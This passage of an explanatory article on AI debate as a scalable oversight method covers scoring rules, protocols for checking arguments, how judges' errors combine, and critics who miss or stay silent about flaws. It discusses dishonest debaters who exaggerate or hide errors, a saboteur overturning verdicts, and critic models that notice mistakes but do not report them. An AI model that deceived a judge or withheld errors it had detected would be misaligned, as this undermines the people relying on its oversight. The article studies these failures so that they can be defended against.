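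- **True (98% of cases):** ln(0.98 / 0.9999) ≈ −0.02
- **False (2% of cases):** ln(0.02 / 0.0001) ≈ 5.30

Her average lead is 0.98 × (−0.02) + 0.02 × 5.30, or about 0.09. The debater who exaggerates still comes out slightly ahead in 98 cases out of 100, but loses by a lot in the other two, when the claim is false. Developers therefore have to train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their number of wins, and they need enough debates for the rare, large penalties to have an effect.

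Irving and colleagues had noticed a related problem with scoring a debate only as a win or loss. A Go player who is behind will start a large, risky fight, because losing by more is no worse than losing by a little. A losing debater might take similar risks with misleading claims. They suggested letting the judge give one debater any score from −1 to 1 and the other its negative, so that a gamble that worsens the average result also lowers the expected score.

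### Writing everything out and checking one step

A single-path debate leaves most of the argument unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, have Alice write out all of it, yet the judge still reads very little. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes down every step of her reasoning, ending with her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
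3. The judge reads only those lines. If the step is correct, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

One motivating case is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A lawyer would read only a few sentences that the debaters disagree about, and that number would not grow with the length of the contract.

The name "doubly efficient" refers to the judge's and the honest debater's workloads. Under the assumptions of the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might have to search through every possible solution to win. In the 2024 protocol, if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, only slightly more than solving it alone. A dishonest opponent can have unlimited computing power and still lose. An honest Bob repeats the whole computation, compares it with Alice's, and points to a step that doesn't follow.

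Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) count how few bits the judge has to read. Suppose Alice's argument is a circuit of about a million simple logical operations. Bob needs 20 bits to identify the operation that is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus one for the result Alice gave for that operation and two for its inputs, for a total of 23. If the circuit is a thousand levels deep, following a path from the output to an input could take 1,001 bits, so having Alice write out every result can save the judge work when an argument is deep. But this analysis again assumes all-powerful debaters, and one bit can represent a judgment that takes a person an hour.

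Human judgments also vary from person to person, which creates a problem that Irving and colleagues could not solve in 2018. If an argument includes chance events, Alice can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible together, such as a hundred coins all landing heads. No single step is false, so Bob can't point to an error. In the 2024 protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and then she and Bob each supply a random number. The two numbers together determine the outcome, so neither debater controls it. Bob can stop at any step and dispute the probability Alice stated.

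For example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes her estimate, the experimenters ask a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version works well only when small errors in the individual probabilities barely affect the final answer. That is true of an average over many people, but not of whether the number who said yes is odd or even. The guarantee is also weaker, since the honest side wins at least 60% of the time and the debaters have to repeat the debate for more certainty. The number of human judgments is constant, but it can be large. Even when the error in the final answer is no larger than the error in the individual probabilities, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million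 judgments to settle one disputed step. Those constants were chosen to make a proof work, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgments.

The debaters do most of the work. Alice must be able to write an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and both debaters must predict accurately what people would say about each step. After training, Bob still examines Alice's answers, and users trust an answer only if he raises no objection. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open what happens when the judge is systematically wrong about some questions.

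For the tree with 10,000 leaves, Alice would write out every leaf and all 1,111 splits, and Bob would check them, so that a person could give one verdict. Li and colleagues note that the debaters' running time still grows as q^d, which they consider infeasible in most cases. At width q = 10 and depth d = 12, the tree would have a trillion leaves, while a single path would require 120 answers. But Alice has to know those answers, and if she can find them only by working through the leaves below, following a single path saves time only for the judge. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that models would know such answers through their own concepts and would need to spell out only the parts that an opponent disputed.

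## Combining verdicts from the bottom up

When a full-tree debate over the billing change ends, the engineer has 27 verdicts, one for each leaf, and needs one answer about whether to merge. A judge who is right about almost every leaf can still reach the wrong answer at the root. How often this happens depends on the rule for combining verdicts, the number of leaves, and whether the judge's mistakes tend to occur together.

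### The main rules

| Rule | What it keeps from the threads | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | Whether any leaf failed | How many failed, and how sure the judge was |
| Any suffices | Whether at least one leaf held | Every leaf that failed |
| Majority | Whether more than half the leaves held | Which ones held, and how much each matters |
| Weighted probabilities | How sure the judge was of each leaf, and how much it counts | The reasons, and usually the links between leaves |
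| Written synthesis | The reasons and links that the writer notices | Whatever the writer leaves out |

The first three rules use only yes-or-no verdicts, which can hide a lot of doubt. Suppose the judge thinks each of the 27 billing leaves is 97% likely to be true, independently of the others. She accepts them all, so "all must hold" accepts the root. But the chance that all 27 are true is 0.97^27, or about 44%, so it is more likely than not that some customer's bill changes. A rule that multiplied the probabilities would have shown the 44%.

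Weights matter when some leaves are more important than others. In the drug example, suppose trial 1 had 6,000 patients and the other eight had 500 each. Trial 1 found more deaths among patients on D, and the other eight found fewer. The claim passes by eight to one under a majority rule, but fails by 6,000 to 4,000 if each trial is weighted by its number of patients. Alice and Bob will want different weights, so they need to agree on them before they know the verdicts.

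A model that reads all the transcripts and writes a conclusion can use information that the other methods ignore. For example, it might detect that the debaters assumed the old price list in the thread on taxes and the new one in the thread on discounts. But it follows no fixed rule, so nobody can calculate its error rate from the judge's. The engineer also has to decide whether to trust its conclusion. Alice and Bob could debate that too, much as they debate whether a set of sub-claims implies its parent.

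### How leaf errors reach the root

Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts a false leaf after reading its thread, and *b* the chance that she rejects a true one. Suppose there are *n* leaves, *k* of them false, and all must hold. She has to accept every leaf for the rule to accept the root. If her errors are independent, the chance of this is

P(root accepted) = a^k (1 − b)^(n − k).

For the 27 billing leaves, this gives:

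- **No false leaf, b = 0.01:** 0.99^27 ≈ 0.76
- **No false leaf, b = 0.05:** 0.95^27 ≈ 0.25
- **One false leaf, a = 0.2, b = 0.01:** 0.2 × 0.99^26 ≈ 0.15

So a judge who wrongly rejects one true leaf in 20 will block three out of four harmless changes. To let 95% of them through, she would have to wrongly reject no more than about one in 500. In the tree with 10,000 leaves, the limit would be about one in 195,000, which is not a realistic standard for a human reader.

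This kind of carelessness makes the rule look better at catching faults. If *b* rises from 0.01 to 0.05, the chance of accepting a change with one false leaf falls from 15% to 5%. It falls because the judge is more likely to reject one of the 26 true leaves, not because she is better at spotting the false one. She therefore blocks the change for the wrong reason more often and sends the engineer to the wrong part of the code.

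One remedy is to have a second judge reread every rejected leaf, and to reject the leaf only if both judges do. If both judges have the same error rates, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, and err independently, the chance of accepting a harmless change rises from 25% to 93%. But the chance of accepting a change with one false leaf also rises, from 5% to 34%, because either judge can now accept the false leaf.

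"Any suffices" has the opposite weakness. If all *n* leaves are false, the rule accepts the root with probability 1 − (1 − a)^n, which is 37% for nine leaves and *a* = 0.05. Alice therefore benefits from adding weak arguments, since each gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, whereas under "all must hold" she benefits from leaving sub-claims out.

Majority rules can reduce errors as verdicts move up the tree. Suppose all 27 leaves are true, the judge gets each one wrong 20% of the time, and every parent needs at least two of its three children to hold. The error rate falls to about 10% one level up, 3% at the next, and 0.3% at the root. If every parent instead needed all three children to hold, the root would be wrongly rejected 99.8% of the time. But the billing claim can't use a majority rule, because one wrong bill is enough to make it false.

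These calculations also assume that judges have stable error rates, which may not be true. In Ought's experiments, people often disagreed about whether a step was valid.

### Majorities and shared errors

A majority rule corrects a judge's errors well only when the true result isn't close. Suppose all nine drug trials found fewer deaths, and the judge is right about each one 80% of the time. If her errors are independent, she is right about at least five trials, and the majority rule gives the correct answer, 98% of the time. But if only five of the trials found fewer deaths, and she is also right 80% of the time about the other four, the majority rule gives the correct answer only 61% of the time.

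The figure of 0.98 also depends on the errors being independent. If they all have the same cause, such as the judge misreading a type of chart that appears in every trial, she gets all nine right or all nine wrong. The majority is then right 80% of the time, and adding a hundred more trials with the same type of chart wouldn't help.

Partly shared errors can be even worse. Suppose that in 36% of debates the judge is wrong about five of the nine trials, chosen at random, and that in the rest she makes no mistakes. She is still right about each trial 80% of the time, because her error rate is 0.36 × 5/9 = 0.2. But five errors are just enough to reverse the majority, so the majority is right only 64% of the time.

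When all the leaves must hold, shared errors can help. At *b* = 0.05, a judge who wrongly rejects either all 27 true leaves or none of them accepts a true root 95% of the time, compared with 25% when her errors are independent. But shared errors also make her more likely to miss several false leaves at once. With two false leaves and *a* = 0.2, she misses both 4% of the time if her errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always coincide. So an experimenter who measures only the judge's accuracy on single leaves can't tell how reliable her root verdicts are.

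### Answers that depend on one another

Even with a perfectly consistent judge, multiplying probabilities can give the wrong answer when sub-claims are related. In the drug example, multiplying Bob's probabilities made it look possible that both of the conflicting death counts were right. Multiplying can also make a true claim look doubtful. Suppose the nine yen leaves in the billing tree all depend on one rounding function, which Bob thinks is 90% likely to be correct. He gives each leaf 90%, and the product is 0.9^9, or 39%. But if the function is correct, all nine leaves are true, so the combined probability should be 90%.

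For any two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Under Barnes and Christiano's conditioning rule, Bob therefore gives the first yen leaf 90% and each later leaf 100%, assuming the leaves before it are true. But whoever judges the ninth leaf has to know what to assume about the first eight, and if one of those is false, she is judging a hypothetical case.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead has Bob give a probability to every combination of answers. The two death counts have four combinations. Bob gives 50% to "only the first is right", 50% to "only the second is right", and 0% to the other two. This method can represent any dependence between sub-claims, but *q* sub-claims have 2^q combinations. The nine trials have 512, and 27 leaves under a single parent would have more than 134 million, so each claim has to be split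 into only a few sub-claims at a time.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The judge's error rate on single leaves can limit the error rate at the root, but doesn't determine it. How tight the limit is depends on the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which measures how easily wrong answers hidden among many right ones can overturn the verdict on the parent claim.

To calculate it, start with a list of answers to the sub-claims and the verdict that the rule gives. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would reverse the verdict if all of them changed. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight w_B. The weights of all the blocks that contain a given answer may add up to at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight possible:

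ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B, and Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every answer i.

A saboteur could pick a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights, and make every answer in it wrong. The verdict on the parent would then always be wrong, but each answer would be wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. If ρ is 50, the saboteur can overturn the verdict every time even though each answer is at least 98% reliable.

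Three cases show how much ρ can vary:

- **All *n* sub-claims must hold, and all are true.** One wrong answer reverses the verdict, so each answer is a sensitive block by itself and can have weight 1. This gives ρ = n.
- **66 of 99 studies support a claim that needs a majority.** At least 17 of the 66 have to be wrong to bring the count below 50. The saboteur does best by choosing 17 at random, so each is wrong with probability 17/66, and ρ = 66/17, or about 3.9.
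- **50 of 99 studies support it.** One wrong study among the 50 is enough, so ρ = 50.

Li and colleagues give the value for a two-thirds majority as 4 because they work with proportions rather than whole studies. One sixth of all the studies have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the two thirds in favour.

A second calculation confirms that no other weighting gives a larger total. It gives each answer *i* a score t_i of zero or more, chosen so that the scores in every sensitive block sum to at least 1 and the total over all answers is as small as possible. This smallest total always equals the largest total weight. In the second case, each of the 66 studies gets a score of 1/17. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so its scores sum to at least 1, and the total is again 66/17. The scores also show where a critic should look, and Li and colleagues base a debate protocol on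 them.

A result that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability provides the link to error rates. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the parent is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on one another. An earlier version of their paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition limits only the probability that each answer, taken separately, is wrong.

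For the nine favourable trials, five have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong, so ρ = 9/5. With ε = 0.2, the majority can be wrong up to 36% of the time, which is the rate in the example with partly shared errors. For a true billing claim with 27 leaves and a 1% error rate, the limit is 27%, close to the 24% for independent errors. For the 50 studies out of 99, a 2% error rate per study can make the verdict wrong every time.

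The value of ρ depends on the answers as well as on the rule. If all 27 billing leaves must hold and exactly one is false, only changing that answer can reverse the verdict, so ρ = 1. A low value therefore means that few leaves could contain an error that reverses the verdict, not that reversing it takes many errors. In this example, the engineer knows exactly which leaf to check again.

Sensitivity also multiplies from level to level. The billing tree has ρ = 3 at each of its three splits, so ρ for the whole tree is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If every split had 99 sub-claims and a two-thirds majority, a three-level tree would have 970,299 leaves but a ρ of only about 59.

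Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or law. The billing claim is more like a mathematical proof, which they give as a contrasting case because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion.

### Recursive book summarisation

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tested an early form of written synthesis on whole novels, without debaters. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. An average book had about 200 passages of around 600 tokens each. The model reduced each passage to at most 128 tokens, combined 10 to 13 of these summaries at the next level, and usually reached the final summary after three rounds of combining.

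The researchers trained the model on summaries that people had written and on their choices between pairs of model summaries. These people saw only the text that the model had to summarise at that step, which saved time. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took over an hour more. A single step in the tree took less than a fiftieth as long.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received the same scores but were significantly better on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events.

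The summaries of whole books also scored well below those from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up from level to level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reviewer one level up would have seen the proposal in the input and had no reason to question it.

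Information can also be lost even when every step is correct. If small details scattered through a novel show that one character is growing to resent another, each may be too minor for its chapter summary, and the final summary will then omit the resentment. Similarly, a clue in a mystery may look unimportant until the last chapter. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages as context, but earlier passages can't show that a detail will matter later.

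Training the model on the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the opening passages of each book and the summary that combined them did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. One possible reason is that people found the upper levels harder to judge, and they agreed less often when the summaries they were given were less coherent. Wu and colleagues suggested letting reviewers consult the original text whenever a summary seemed confused, but they did not try this, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

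Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it. A person checking the result still has 12 hours of reading to do, and some later methods split up the checking instead. *FActScore* (2023) breaks a text into individual facts and compares each with a knowledge source. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2023) turns an informal proof into formal steps that a computer can check exactly, although the formal theorem may not match the original claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that such methods leave open how many checks must pass before someone should accept the whole.

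### Bounding the error of each check

The 2026 paper answers this for a person who questions a single model, with no opposing debater. Each check needs two numbers. The first, *f*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check that someone carries out incorrectly, so its overall chance of passing is at most

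p = 1 − c(1 − f).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/p after every check that passes. They reject the claim as soon as a check fails and accept it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk they will take of accepting a false claim. For example, if *f* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.99, then p = 0.505 and each pass nearly doubles the score. With δ = 0.05, the score must reach 20, which takes five passes.

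The theorem guarantees that the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the model outputs. The chance that a true claim passes is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the model responds adequately and the chance that the person checks correctly. In the example, this lower bound is 0.99^5, or about 95%, if the model always responds adequately. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but gives a true claim another chance to fail, as an extra leaf does under "all must hold".

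Unlike the formula with *a* and *b*, this result does not assume errors are independent. Each bound has to hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, including mistakes the person did not notice.

The method works poorly when one fault is hidden among many leaves, for the same reason that following random paths through the billing tree is inefficient. If the engineer draws one of the 27 leaves at random for each check, with *c* = 0.99, she needs 81 passes to reach δ = 0.05, and the guarantee for a harmless change is only 44%. Checking every leaf once would raise that guarantee to 76% and limit the chance of missing the fault to 1%.

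Splitting works better when each small check tests the whole claim. In an example about multiplying matrices, the person can either repeat the whole multiplication or, with the same total effort, run five short random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time. The targets are at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong result and a 10% chance of rejecting a right one. The five tests meet both, with bounds of 3.3% and 8.9%. The full multiplication misses the first target, at 6.2%, because the person is more likely to make a slip.

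However, this comparison depends on assumed figures for how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet both targets.

For a debate thread, any value of *f* or *a* is hard to justify. In the matrix example, *f* comes from the mathematics of the test. If a judge accepted 20% of false leaves in past debates, that figure is only an average, and a debater who has learned which false leaves she tends to accept can make her error rate much higher.

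## When the critique in one thread misses a misconception

A judge can weigh only the objections that a critic raises. If Bob overlooks a false belief that supports a sub-claim, the judge may reason well about everything in the thread and still accept the sub-claim. Other threads may rest on the same belief, in which case the combination rule treats one mistake as several independent findings.

### One misreading in ten threads

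The claim that drug D reduces deaths in heart failure has eleven leaves: the trials counted deaths, they allocated patients at random, and each of the nine trials found fewer deaths among patients on D. Suppose the reports give only a combined count, "death or readmission", of patients who died or had to return to hospital. In trial 5 the count is 45 for D and 60 for the placebo. Alice and Bob both mistake these figures for deaths.

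1. In the first thread, Alice claims that the trials counted deaths. Bob objects that they followed patients for only six months. Alice replies that heart failure kills quickly enough for six months to be informative, and the judge accepts the leaf.
2. In the second thread, the judge accepts that the trials allocated patients at random, which is true.
3. In each of the nine trial threads, Alice quotes two figures and Bob checks them against the report. They match, and the judge accepts all nine leaves.
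4. The program accepts the root. A model writing a synthesis would see ten favourable verdicts that seem to support one another, plus the one on random allocation.

D may only keep patients out of hospital. It may also save lives, but these trials don't show that, so the judge should have rejected ten leaves as unproven. What happens to the root depends on where a critic raises the point:

| Claim | Nobody raises it | Only the first thread does | Only trial 5's thread does | All ten threads do |
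|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trials counted deaths | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| They allocated patients at random | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Trial leaves accepted | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Most trials found fewer deaths | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Root | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

If only trial 5's critic notices the misconception, he wins his thread, but the root claim still passes by eight trials to one. The majority rule is meant to stop an occasional bad trial from deciding the result, but here it also overrides a correct objection.

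Suppose each of the ten critics has a 30% chance of noticing the misreading, independently of the others, and the judge always accepts the point. At least one critic notices in 97% of debates. But the root claim is rejected only if the first critic notices or at least five of the trial critics do, which happens in 37% of debates. If the critics are copies of one model, and either all notice the misreading or none do, the root claim is rejected in 30% of debates, the same rate as in a flat debate with a single critic who has a 30% chance of noticing.

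### When the critic shares the belief

When Alice and Bob share a false belief, the transcripts show almost no sign of it. Bob writes "deaths" wherever Alice does, and "readmission" appears only inside quotations, if at all, so the thread looks like one with no error. Flat debate has the same problem, although a critic who reads all nine reports sees the phrase nine times and has more chances to think about it.

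*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives a rough idea of how often critics miss flaws. A model proposed solutions to about a thousand programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, then acted as critic and decided whether to agree with each solution. Because the critic was free to agree, the results reflect what it noticed rather than how well it could argue for an assigned side. Across five pairs of debater and judge models, the critic endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of all debates. The best critic (Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the puzzles) endorsed 22% of the wrong solutions, and the worst (gpt-oss-120B, on the programs) endorsed 53%.

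When critics missed errors on the puzzles, it was mostly because they accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of against the puzzle. The study calls this frame inheritance. Bob makes this mistake when he confirms that 45 and 60 match the report without asking what they count. Another model sorted the transcripts into categories like this one and no person checked its work, so the exact share of each category is uncertain.

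Models also miss false premises when nobody is defending them. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that contained a flawed premise, and the models detected the flaw 52% of the time on average. Once a model had detected the flaw, it could usually locate it and choose a sensible response. Answering these requests is very different from reading a clinical trial, but the difficulty is similar because both require the model to question something nobody asked it to question.

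A critic may recognise a misconception and not mention it. Saunders, Yeh and Wu (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had inserted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, and on most tasks they were better at criticising their own output, even though that output was harder to criticise. But the study also found signs that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not express as a critique. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, found that critics also helped people review computer code, but sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

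*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when mistakes were inserted into a model's chain of reasoning, the model could still reach the right answer without ever mentioning them. This is harmless if people only want the answer, but it makes the model a bad critic. Bob could notice that the figures include readmissions, conclude from other knowledge that D works anyway, and leave the judge believing that the trials counted deaths. The researchers also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that accompanies silent correction, and they could control error detection by adjusting it. In a debate, this would help only if Bob also reported the errors he detected.

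### When the critic attacks a lesser flaw

Bob's objection about six months of follow-up is in one respect worse than no objection, because a later reader who sees a relevant objection, a reasonable reply and a verdict may conclude that the claim survived a serious challenge. One way to detect this problem is to ask whether the leaf would be false if the objection were right. A longer follow-up wouldn't change what the trials counted, so Bob's objection didn't test the leaf.

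Flat debate is probably worse here. Its critic has a fixed number of turns for the whole argument and must divide them among follow-up, allocation, outcomes and nine sets of figures. In the tree debate, Bob could have used every turn of the first thread on what the trials counted, but he didn't.

Automated reviewers of scientific papers provide some evidence on limited attention. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields and counted how many each system caught. On a set of 24 papers, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5 caught the most, at 71.6%. Reviewer3, a commercial system that returns only a few high-priority comments, caught 26.5%. Another selective system, coarse, caught 20.7% when running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while OpenAIReview caught 55.8% on the same model. Nguyen and colleagues think selectiveness probably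 explains the low scores. They add that the comparison may be unfair to selective systems, since a reviewer who ignores a wrong sign in an equation to report a fatal flaw is doing the job well. A debate critic who has to be brief also needs to pick out the most important flaws, and a count of caught errors doesn't measure that ability.

### When the flaw lies outside the thread

Suppose that in another thread, Alice proves random allocation by quoting the protocol of trial 5, and the quoted passage defines the outcome as "death or readmission within six months". The critic in the first thread needs that definition but never sees it. Each transcript is consistent on its own, but anyone who reads both can see that they conflict. In a flat debate, the quotation and the claim it undermines would be in the same transcript, so Bob would have a better chance of noticing the conflict.

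Some flaws don't appear in any single thread. Suppose five of the nine trials found fewer deaths, but two of those five, trials 3 and 7, are reports on the same patients. All the leaf verdicts are correct and none of them conflict. But there are only eight separate trials, and four of eight is not a majority. To notice this, someone has to compare patients across threads. Bob may then raise it, but only in the debate over whether the sub-claims imply their parent. In a flat debate he could raise it at any time.

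A critic may still do better reading a paper one passage at a time, with context from the rest of the paper, than reading it all at once. Nguyen and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 review each paper in a single pass, and it caught 59.8% of the planted errors. OpenAIReview, using the same model, caught 71.6%. It reads each passage alongside the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, assumptions and claims. Most of the improvement was in errors that can depend on distant passages. The detection rate rose from 67.0% to 85.2% for flaws in experimental design or analysis, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for small slips in formulas.

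So dividing the work can help if each part comes with a summary of the rest. The "coarse" system is closer to a tree debate, because separate agents review the sections in parallel and an editor merges their comments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash it caught less than a single pass (20.7% against 31.0%), but its editor discards comments on purpose, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap comes from that and how much from isolating the agents.

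In the drug debate, each thread could start with a shared list of terms and the passages that define them. The list would have to quote the reports, because if Alice or a model paraphrased the outcome as "deaths", the misreading would spread to every thread.

### When the judge dismisses the objection

If Bob does raise the point, the judge may still reply that any serious trial of a heart drug counts deaths. This failure is the easiest to find afterwards, because the transcript contains the objection.

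In one programming debate from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic correctly pointed out that the program fails when its input is 0, where it should print 1 but prints 4. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0 that didn't exist, then ruled for the proposer with 99% confidence. The critic had wrongly said that the program prints 0, but the judge never addressed the case. Among its correct verdicts, this judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic and in 16% to 31% with one.

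Judges also bring their own beliefs to a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research and lost interest. Next, they read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements, and chose again.

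| Judge's general belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |

Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the improvement across all 92 people is. The percentages imply that 36 of the 45 people with a false general belief began with the wrong specific answer, and that 23 of those 36 kept it. One debater always argued for the true statement, so a missing critique can't explain these errors. The study therefore measures how often judges resist a correction, not how often critics fail to offer one.

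It is also unclear how well a correction carries over to other questions. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58% of the time, with a confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes chance. A judge who learns in one thread that "death or readmission" doesn't mean death may not apply this in the next.

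The researchers instructed model judges to hold false beliefs. After the debate, these judges' accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. The researchers asked the judges both to adopt a point of view and to be willing to revise it, so some judges may have been playing a role.

A tree debate helps with a judge who holds on to a false belief only if different people judge different threads, and even then they may share that belief. When the researchers grouped the human judges in threes, groups in which most members held the false general belief were right 41.7% of the time after the debate, slightly less often than individual judges who held it.

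### Remedies across threads

*Critics from different model families.* In the planted-error test, six models running the same review system caught 83.3% of the errors between them, 11.7 percentage points more than the best one alone. That gain is useful but small for six models. Given their separate catch rates, only 0.7% of the errors would have escaped all six if their misses had been independent, but 16.7% did. Shared blind spots could explain the difference. The models may also have been right to ignore some of the planted errors, since an audit of 40 found that two weren't errors and five were ambiguous.

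Panels of judges show a similar pattern. *SLMJury* (2026) formed all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judge models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points above the best single model, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Mixing models seems to help more when the judges discuss a case. In the study of prior beliefs, minority judges on seven-judge panels made up of one model gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. But the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole difference. Models from several companies could also all misread "death or readmission" if they had learned from medical articles that use the phrase loosely.

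*Overlapping sub-questions.* A second route to the same fact can expose a false belief that no critic suspects. Suppose Alice must also say how many patients in trial 5 the national death register lists as dead. Her reading of the trial report implies 105, but the register lists 38. The extra thread has to use different evidence, because another question about the trial report would probably repeat the misreading, and the matching answers would make the judge more confident without good reason. Each overlap also adds a thread to judge, and someone still has to notice that the two figures disagree.

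*A final critic who reads every thread* could find the protocol quotation or the duplicated patients. At ten minutes a thread, a person would need nearly two hours to read the drug debate, and a tree with thousands of leaves would need a model as the critic. The critic's instructions matter a great deal. In *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), five model critics with different specialities, such as methodology or reproducibility, worked in isolation and looked for unacknowledged limitations in a paper, while an opponent defended the paper against each claim. A final review then reconsidered the surviving claims from all five points of view, and could drop, merge or relabel them.

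The benchmark consisted of 414 papers with 1,905 limitations that peer reviewers or later papers had pointed out. Adding the final review raised precision, the share of claims that were sound, from 34.6% to 40.3%. The share of known limitations covered by ten claims rose only from 34.0% to 36.1%, as one would expect, since the review re-examines existing objections and doesn't search for new ones. The review would not have found the misreading in the drug debate, where there was no objection to re-examine.

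There is also a case for making the final critic a person. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human reviews of 70 papers. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as its novelty. On average, people raised nine concerns about each paper as a whole that none of the AI systems raised. It is unclear whether people would be equally good at noticing that ten threads share a misreading.

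*Reopening a thread when another contradicts it.* If trial 5's critic wins his point, the organisers can present it to the judge in the other nine threads. With independent critics who each have a 30% chance of noticing the misconception, this raises the chance of rejecting the root from 37% to 97%, because one successful critic is now enough. If the critics share all their blind spots, the chance stays at 30%.

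Reopening has a drawback, because critics also object to true claims. In the programming debates, gpt-oss-120B objected to about 4% of correct solutions, the lowest rate of any critic, and Qwen3.5-35B objected to 16%, the highest. If the rate were 5% per thread, a debate with eleven threads whose claims are all true would have a 43% chance of at least one false objection. The judge should therefore rule on an objection before the objection reopens anything. A cautious organiser might also have a second judge confirm the ruling, since a mistaken ruling would now spread as easily as a correct one.

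### Measuring the miss rate with planted errors

None of these remedies measures how many misconceptions still get through. To estimate this, an experimenter could plant some. She could take nine reports that count deaths, change the outcome in each to "death or readmission", and run the whole tree. She would record separately whether any critic raised the change, whether the judge accepted the point, and whether the root claim was rejected. These records would show whether a misconception got through because no critic raised it, because the judge dismissed the objection, or because the combination rule let the root claim stand even though the judge had accepted the objection. She would also run the unaltered reports to count false alarms, much as *RPCBench* compared 400 pairs of clean and corrupted requests.

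She would need many such tests. If critics catch 28 of 40 planted misconceptions, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

It also matters who writes the errors. Nguyen and colleagues used one language model to write them, another to filter them, and language models as reviewers. They warn that the errors may lean towards the kinds that such models notice, which would inflate the catch rate. Human-written errors, like those Saunders and colleagues used, partly avoid this problem, but people can't deliberately plant misconceptions they hold themselves.

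### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake: they mark a first catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. Here, two critics examine the same debate separately. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws. If he finds half of all flaws, his 10 must be half of the total:

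N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each critic found and m is the number they both found. Between them they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so the estimate leaves 4 unseen.

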